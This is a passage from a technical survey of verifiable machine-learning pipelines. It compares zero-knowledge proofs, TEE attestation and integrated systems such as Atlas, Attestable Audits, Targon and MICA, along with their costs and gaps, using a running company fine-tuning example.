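Balan and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. The first is selection, where a developer removes unsuitable or copyrighted material, often with another AI model. Proving this step could require a separate proof for each of that model's decisions. The second is transformation, such as converting text into tokens or unpacking a compressed photograph. A camera's signature covers the compressed file, but the training program reads the unpacked pixels, so there must also be evidence that the pixels came from that file.

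They suggest extending the proofs of training and inference to start from the raw data. Existing work covers only parts of this. They cite one system that proves two standard mathematical transformations and another that proves basic table operations such as filtering, sorting and joining. Until proofs cover the rest, the company can use a signed stage record, which requires trusting whoever ran the stage, or PAL\*M, which attests data preparation inside a TEE and requires trusting the makers of the hardware.

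#### What the proofs cost

Balan and colleagues collected the figures below, which date from early 2025 or before.

| What the system proved | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Training a small image classifier with batches of 128 (VeriML) | 16.7 seconds to prove and 1.2 to verify, compared with 1.5 seconds for the calculation alone |
| One update of a network with 10 million parameters (zkDL) | Less than a second, using a GPU |
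| Inference with a network of 15 million parameters | 50 to 275 seconds for two of the proof systems tested |
| Inference with nanoGPT, a small language model | 46 seconds to prove, 2.7 to verify, and a proof of 0.7 MB |
| Audits with ZKAUDIT | $108 for a copyright audit, $8,456 for the most expensive audit |

VeriML saves work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training. A modern GPU can make an update of the size tested in zkDL in roughly a millisecond, so zkDL's proof is slow by comparison. This fits Ge and colleagues' more recent estimate that proofs of private training can take over 1,000 times as long as the training itself, even with 10 million parameters. At that ratio, proving a job as long as the company's, which took 7 hours and 40 minutes, would take more than 319 days. The company's model probably has far more than 10 million parameters, which would make the proof slower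 still.

Proofs of inference are closer to practical use, because a provider can deliver the reply at once and prove it later. It can also commit to all its replies first and then prove only some of them. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layers of the model. Its list of threats includes a provider that knows in advance which layers an auditor will check and tampers only with the others, so the auditor has to keep that choice secret. The proof keeps the weights secret, but the provider still reads the customer's question.

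### Trust, cost and coverage

| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust | Measured cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of execution (EVOLVE) | The chip maker, the monitor and the compiler extension | 1.07 times the request time for decision trees and 2.13 times for small neural networks, on average | Which operation wrote the output of a request on a CPU; no work on a GPU |
| Recomputed training steps (Ge and colleagues) | The maker of the processor's TEE, the checking program and its tolerance | 4.4% to 14.9% more time on language tasks, with 10% of steps checked | Frequent cheating in a whole training job; a few false steps can escape |
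| Recomputed answers (TOPLOC and DiFR) | The verifier's own copy of the model, and the tolerance | One pass through the model for each answer checked | The model and the precision behind the sampled answers; in TOPLOC, not which model chose the words |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and the circuit | Can exceed 1,000 times the training time with 10 million parameters | Every step from the processed data to the committed model |
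| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The cryptography and the circuit | 46 seconds for nanoGPT | The whole calculation behind each proved answer, without revealing the weights |

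## Complete systems for training and inference, and their costs

So far the company has had to choose its gate, its recorder and its attestation tools separately. Several groups have combined such parts into single systems. Doing so raises new problems, such as where the verifier should run and whether each stage can supply the evidence the next one needs.

### How Atlas checks an input

Atlas, a system from Intel Labs, tracks a model from data preparation to deployment. A program called the attestation client runs beside each pipeline and sends records to a shared transparency log, which also stores the golden values. If the hosting provider ran Atlas, September's fine-tuning job would go as follows.

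1. The client hashes `tickets-clean`, `base-model` and the other inputs, and asks the verification service to check them.
2. The service confirms that the expected parties signed the records for these inputs and that the digests match the golden values.
3. It reads the record of the operation that produced each input, and uses the TEE evidence in the record to confirm that the expected software ran.
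4. It follows each input's lineage back through earlier records, as far as the policy requires.
5. If everything passes, the job runs in a TEE while the client records changes to the weights and settings.
6. The client hashes `tuned-model` and signs a new record with a key that the TEE generated. The record includes the hash of the record behind each input.

Besides changing its fine-tuning stage, the company would have to move its prepare stage from an ordinary server to a TEE, because the check on operations needs TEE evidence from that stage. The developer of `base-model` would also have to use Atlas. Otherwise, the model's lineage would begin when the company downloaded it, and the policy would have to accept that.

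The log can keep a separate Merkle tree for each pipeline or training cycle and include each tree's root in the next tree. With monthly cycles, September's root would then depend on August's. A verifier who cares only about September can work with a small tree, and a change to August's records would still be detectable.

### What the prototype leaves out

Spoczynski and colleagues built their prototype on Kubeflow, a platform for running machine learning pipelines on Kubernetes. Most of the client is a sidecar, a container that runs next to the job. It retrieves from Kubeflow a record of which stages ran and which artifacts they used, and writes this into C2PA manifests. Existing software could barely produce such manifests for models, so the team wrote its own library of about 2,300 lines. A separate service fetches the evidence from Intel TDX. The team extended Sigstore's Rekor, which serves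 as the log, to check each manifest's signature and measurements before accepting it. The sidecar caches new manifests locally before sending them to the log, so an intruder who controlled the sidecar could rewrite them during that time.

The verifier also runs inside the sidecar, which made the prototype easier to build. But Atlas is meant for a company that distrusts its hosting provider, and this design checks the inputs on the provider's own system. If the sidecar is inside the attested TEE, a quote can at least identify its code. If it is outside, a dishonest provider could replace it with a program that approves everything. The company can avoid relying on the sidecar's verifier by running a second one on its own server with the same records from the log.

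Atlas protects data on its way between the CPU and the GPU, but the prototype does not attest the GPU itself. The record for `tuned-model` would identify the virtual machine that ran `train.py` but contain no reliable evidence about the GPU that did most of the arithmetic. GPU reports like those in the section on hardware could provide that evidence. Spoczynski and colleagues also leave training across several machines to future work.

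They claim that the log helps to detect undeclared dependencies, which seems optimistic because Kubeflow tracks only the artifacts that stages pass to one another. The client would need a file trace to detect an input like `scoring.py`.

### What Atlas costs

Both case studies fine-tune existing models. One takes BERT, an older language model that many companies still use, from fine-tuning to deployment. The other trains a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. The team tried two base models for the reranker, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Each training example contains a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one.

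Generating manifests accounted for most of Atlas's training overhead, which was less than 8%. For the company's September job, 8% would be about 37 minutes. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half, but only relative to the team's own unoptimised version. This result is also preliminary, and Spoczynski and colleagues give percentages without running times, so the figures are hard to apply to a much larger model.

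Checking a component that was already in the cache took nearly constant time. Hashing time grows with file size, so the client probably doesn't rehash cached components. If so, it could still accept `base-model` from the cache after the file had changed, which is why the company's own gate hashes the file every time.

### The released tools

Melara (2025) demonstrated Atlas at an open-source conference in June 2025, and Intel has since released an open-source command-line version, Atlas CLI. According to Intel Labs' *atlas-cli 0.3.0*, the tool writes and verifies manifests for models and datasets, links the two, and compares a manifest with its entry in Rekor. It also supports the OpenSSF Model Signing format, so a team can use Atlas with signatures that other tools can read. Intel Labs warns that the code is unstable and unsuitable for production.

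TDX support is an option that users select during installation. Intel Labs lists it for TDX 1.5 or later on Ubuntu, and only on some Google Cloud machines. A default installation therefore gives the company signed lineage but no hardware evidence that the provider ran the stated software. The manifest library, *atlas-c2pa-lib* (Spoczynski, 2025), is also at an early stage and had reached version 0.1.2 by August 2025.

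*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* connects Atlas CLI to hashing code for Intel GPUs, which speeds up file checks so that verification can keep up with large models. This setup doesn't attest a GPU that trains the model.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) is a paper on AI bills of materials, which list the datasets, libraries and other parts that went into a model. It objects that Atlas uses no standard format for these lists and is hard to add to existing pipelines. The second objection is a little harsh, since with the Kubeflow connection the case studies needed no major changes, but a team that doesn't use Kubeflow would have more work. The paper also criticises systems of this kind for tying users to expensive hardware with a history of side-channel flaws. It describes one alternative, AICert, which uses a TPM's boot measurements to link the training settings,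 dataset hashes and final weights. This works on a server without a TEE, but a TPM does not stop the server's administrator from reading or changing the job's memory.

### A pipeline made from existing tools

A team that already keeps lineage records may prefer to add evidence to them. At an OpenSSF conference, Sun and Evans (2026) of Dell described a pipeline that does this. It uses tools and standards from earlier sections, plus Marquez, a server that collects OpenLineage events.

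| Gap in an ordinary pipeline | What fills it |
|---|---|
| Lineage records are in scattered places | Marquez collects them |
| Nobody can verify the training environment | Remote attestation under the RATS architecture |
| Models have no signatures | SLSA provenance and Sigstore's signing tool, cosign |
| Someone can edit the pipeline's history unnoticed | Adapters put OpenLineage and MLflow events into signed attestation tokens |

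The adapters are the new part, because they add signatures to OpenLineage and MLflow records, which normally have none. If the token also carries evidence about the machine, a gate can check the records and that evidence together.

Sun and Evans say they demonstrated that the pipeline starts operations only after attestation, reaches the same release decision when the process is repeated, and detects stages that are unverified or out of order. In the running example, it should detect an attempt to serve `tuned-model` before the evaluate stage has run. Their summary includes no running times, false alarms or results against a deliberate attacker.

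They introduce the talk by saying that AI models remain outside established frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto. This claim is too broad for signatures on finished models, because NVIDIA has signed its catalogue since 2025. It is more accurate for the records that connect one stage to another.

### Evaluation with Attestable Audits

Unlike training, an evaluation can involve two parties that each need to keep something secret from the other. Suppose a regulator wants an outside auditor to test `tuned-model`. The company doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the company could train on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), both sides send their secrets to a TEE.

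1. The TEE starts from a published software image and creates a key pair. Its attestation covers the image and the public key.
2. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its weights for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area where neither the model's code nor the auditor's can alter the rest of the system.
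4. It publishes one overall score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
5. Later, the serving TEE downloads this attestation. It shuts down if the weights that the company loads have a different hash.
6. With each answer, the customer receives an attestation that covers the model, the question, the answer and the score.

Like an ordinary `eval-report`, this one shows who vouches for a score, but it also shows that the score came from running a particular test on particular weights. The customer can then check that the same weights are producing the responses they receive.

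In the protocol's description, the audit's attestation covers the result, but in the pseudocode, the call to the hardware includes only the hashes of the model and the test. If a program followed the pseudocode literally, someone could attach a false score to a genuine attestation. The call for individual answers does include the score.

#### Testing a smaller copy of the model

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which could not use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a 4-bit quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarization, and ToxicChat for harmful replies.

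For quantized copies, the system adds a step in which a TEE quantizes the full model and attests that the small one came from it. A provider could then serve the full model and present the small one's audit as a valid approximation. However, the attestation doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. On 500 MMLU questions, the 4-bit model in the enclave got 51.4% right, while a 16-bit model on a GPU got 58.9%. Chance could explain a few points of this difference but probably not all of it. The GPU version also had a different context size, so quantization may not be the only cause. In a separate test that counted only readable answers, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions were much closer, at 56.2% and 57.5%.

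The approximation is weakest when someone is trying to cheat. Attackers can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization, so auditors should examine the two versions separately whenever they suspect the provider.

#### What an audit costs

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
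| Ordinary machine with 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine at the enclave's price, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU, according to the paper's price table (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave (2.61 / 0.12). The enclave is also about 110 times slower than the GPU, so 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours instead of about eight minutes.

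Very little of this overhead comes from the protection itself. The enclave ran 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores. It cost twice as much because Amazon's enclaves need a larger machine, with some cores reserved for the host. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. The Blackwell measurements described earlier suggest that a large model could have a much lower overhead. Those tests also used up to eight protected GPUs, which Schnabl and colleagues had thought impossible.

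Serving customers this way would be even slower. Each user session gets a new enclave with empty memory, so that no trace of one user's questions is left for the next. Copying the model into an enclave takes up to two minutes, which the table's figures don't include. That delay is acceptable in a short audit but too long for a customer waiting for a reply.

All parties have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave and runs the cloud. They could repeat the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader could choose which attestation to believe. This would make it harder to get a false score accepted, but it would also increase the risk of theft, because breaking one TEE is enough to expose the weights and the questions.

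### A customer's request to an attested service

A customer can check the server at the serve stage before sending it a question. *tee attestation*, from the documentation of Atlas (a product unrelated to Intel's framework of the same name), describes such a check for a TDX server. If the company's service used this check, the whole path from software to reply might look like this.

1. The company builds its serving image reproducibly, and publishes the image and its expected measurements.
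2. When the server starts, it creates a key for TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, and records the matching certificate in RTMR[3].
3. The customer's program connects and receives the quote and the event log.
4. It verifies both in the usual way, with the published measurements as the expected values.
5. It looks in the log for the entry with the certificate of the current connection. If the entry is there, the connection ends inside the attested machine.
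6. Only then does it send the question.

The customer gets this protection only if the checking program comes from someone other than an attacker. If the company supplies both the server and the web page that checks it, a dishonest employee could change both. The quote identifies the model only if the start-up program adds the digest of `tuned-model` to the register. If several models share the virtual machine, the customer needs something like EVOLVE, from Chantasantitam and colleagues, to learn which one produced the reply.

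Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too large for the user's device. In the design announced in 2024, Apple supplies the expected values by recording the measurements of every production software image in a public append-only log, and it publishes the images for researchers to inspect. The device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements are in the log. Apple therefore cannot secretly send one user's requests to a special version of the software, because that version would either appear in the log or fail the device's check. The user still relies on Apple for the chips, the software and the operation of the servers, while a customer of the company in the running example would divide that trust among Intel, NVIDIA and that company.

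#### Checks made by the service itself

Other services do the checking for their customers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, a network that runs confidential virtual machines on untrusted computers. Each virtual machine starts with an encrypted disk, and a key server releases the key only after the machine's firmware, kernel and initial file system match values recorded in advance. Once running, the system ties NVIDIA's report on the GPU to the Intel quote through the free field.

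Other members of the network, called validators, then collect these quotes to confirm that each machine is still in a valid state. If any check fails, the network immediately marks the machine as offline, so the system fails closed for that machine while the rest of the service keeps running. The validators cannot access Intel's verification service directly, so they send the quotes through the key server. The network has many validators, but it seems to depend on that one server for both the disk keys and the verification results.

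### Components that distrust one another

An attested server can still leak data, because attestation shows which code started but not where that code may send what it reads. Suppose the company adds another supplier's software agent to look up orders and pass questions to `tuned-model`. Customers would have to trust every version of the agent to keep their messages private, even if the agent writes some of its own code while running.

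*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi et al., 2026) presents MICA, which controls the connections between TEEs on one machine. Each party writes a policy that states which other components its TEE may share memory with and whether it may communicate with the host. The policy can also limit what those other components communicate with. The company could allow the agent to reach only the model and an approved network proxy. The firmware blocks a connection if the policies conflict, and a single attestation covers the group of TEEs and their policies.

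MICA's prototype runs on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, where a confidential virtual machine is called a Realm. It added 2% to 4% to a Realm's start time, and loading a policy added about 1.5 seconds. Attesting a group took 246 milliseconds for two Realms and 598 for three. Two Realms can share protected memory, which needs no further encryption, so messages travelled up to 14.5 times faster than encrypted messages through ordinary memory. MICA does not stop leaks through timing or check whether the model is the right one. The company would use it alongside a lineage system such as Atlas.

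### Where standards stand

Most parts of a complete system have their own standards or specifications, including the RATS architecture for attestation, SLSA and in-toto for records of each pipeline stage, and OpenSSF Model Signing for files. None covers the whole path from training data to a single reply.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes one that would. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which has no official standing. Sharif published it on March 31, and it was due to expire on October 2 unless he renewed it. The draft links five signed records, each containing the hash of the one before:

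1. The root of a Merkle tree over the training documents
2. A hash of the weights
3. A record of quantization, if there was any, with the rounding error in each layer
4. A record of deployment, which ties a signing key to the weights and to a hardware quote
5. A signature on every output

The output signature covers a hash of the reply, a hash of the weights, the time, and a number that the service uses only once. The draft makes including a hash of the question optional, although it lists the replay of an old answer to a new question as a threat. Without that hash, a customer would notice a repeated number only if they had received the original answer themselves. The recommended time limit of 300 seconds reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

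The draft also aims to stop providers from secretly switching to a cheaper model, which depends heavily on where the signing key is kept. Sharif suggests keeping keys in a TEE, a TPM or a hardware security module (a device that stores keys and signs on request). A security module protects the key from theft, but it signs whatever the provider's software sends it, so the provider could run a small model and have the module sign the large model's hash. To prevent this, the key has to be in the same TEE as the program that runs the model, and the module should sign only for that program.

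The chain fits the running example poorly. It has no record for fine-tuning, so `tuned-model` could point to the company's tickets but not to `base-model`. The chain also has no place for `eval-report`. When a reply arrives word by word, the signature comes at the end, after the customer has read most of the text. The draft lets a service sign each portion, which would help. The draft includes no implementation or measurements.

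PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.) already supports part of such a chain. It produces a separate attestation for each operation, and a verifier can link these to cover a model's life from data preparation to inference. The company could publish the attestations in a transparency log for its customers. The reliability of this evidence depends on the measured programs and the hardware, and other systems would need a common format to read it.

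### Comparing the systems

| System | Stages covered | When it checks | Whom the user has to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Data preparation to deployment | Before a stage uses an input | The TEE's maker, the log and the verifier | Under 8% of training time, in preliminary tests |
| Sun and Evans | Training to release | Before a stage starts or a model moves on | The attestation hardware, the signers and the adapters | Demonstration only |
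| PAL\*M | Data preparation, training, evaluation and inference | When a verifier reads the quote after an operation | Intel, NVIDIA and the measured programs | 0.10% to 2.3% for fine-tuning, not counting the TEE |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Quantization, evaluation and inference | Before the model loads, and after each answer | Amazon and the published image | About 48 times the GPU price per token |
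| Targon | Rented jobs, including inference | Before the disk opens, and while the machine runs | Intel, NVIDIA and the key server | About 1% to 39% in Asad and Grunseid's serving tests, which used TDX and NVIDIA GPUs on another system |
| MICA | Any group of TEEs on one machine | Before components connect | Arm's architecture, the chip's maker and the firmware | 2% to 4% of start-up time, plus about two seconds |
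| Sharif | Training data to each output, without fine-tuning or evaluation | When the customer receives an answer | The provider's root key and whatever protects the signing keys | No measurements |

The company cannot add these costs together to get a budget, partly because Spoczynski and colleagues do not make clear whether their 8% figure for Atlas includes the TEE's overhead. If it does not, and the 13% that Asad and Grunseid measured for 16-bit training also applies, the September job would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes longer. The delay would be shorter if the 8% already includes part of the TEE's overhead.
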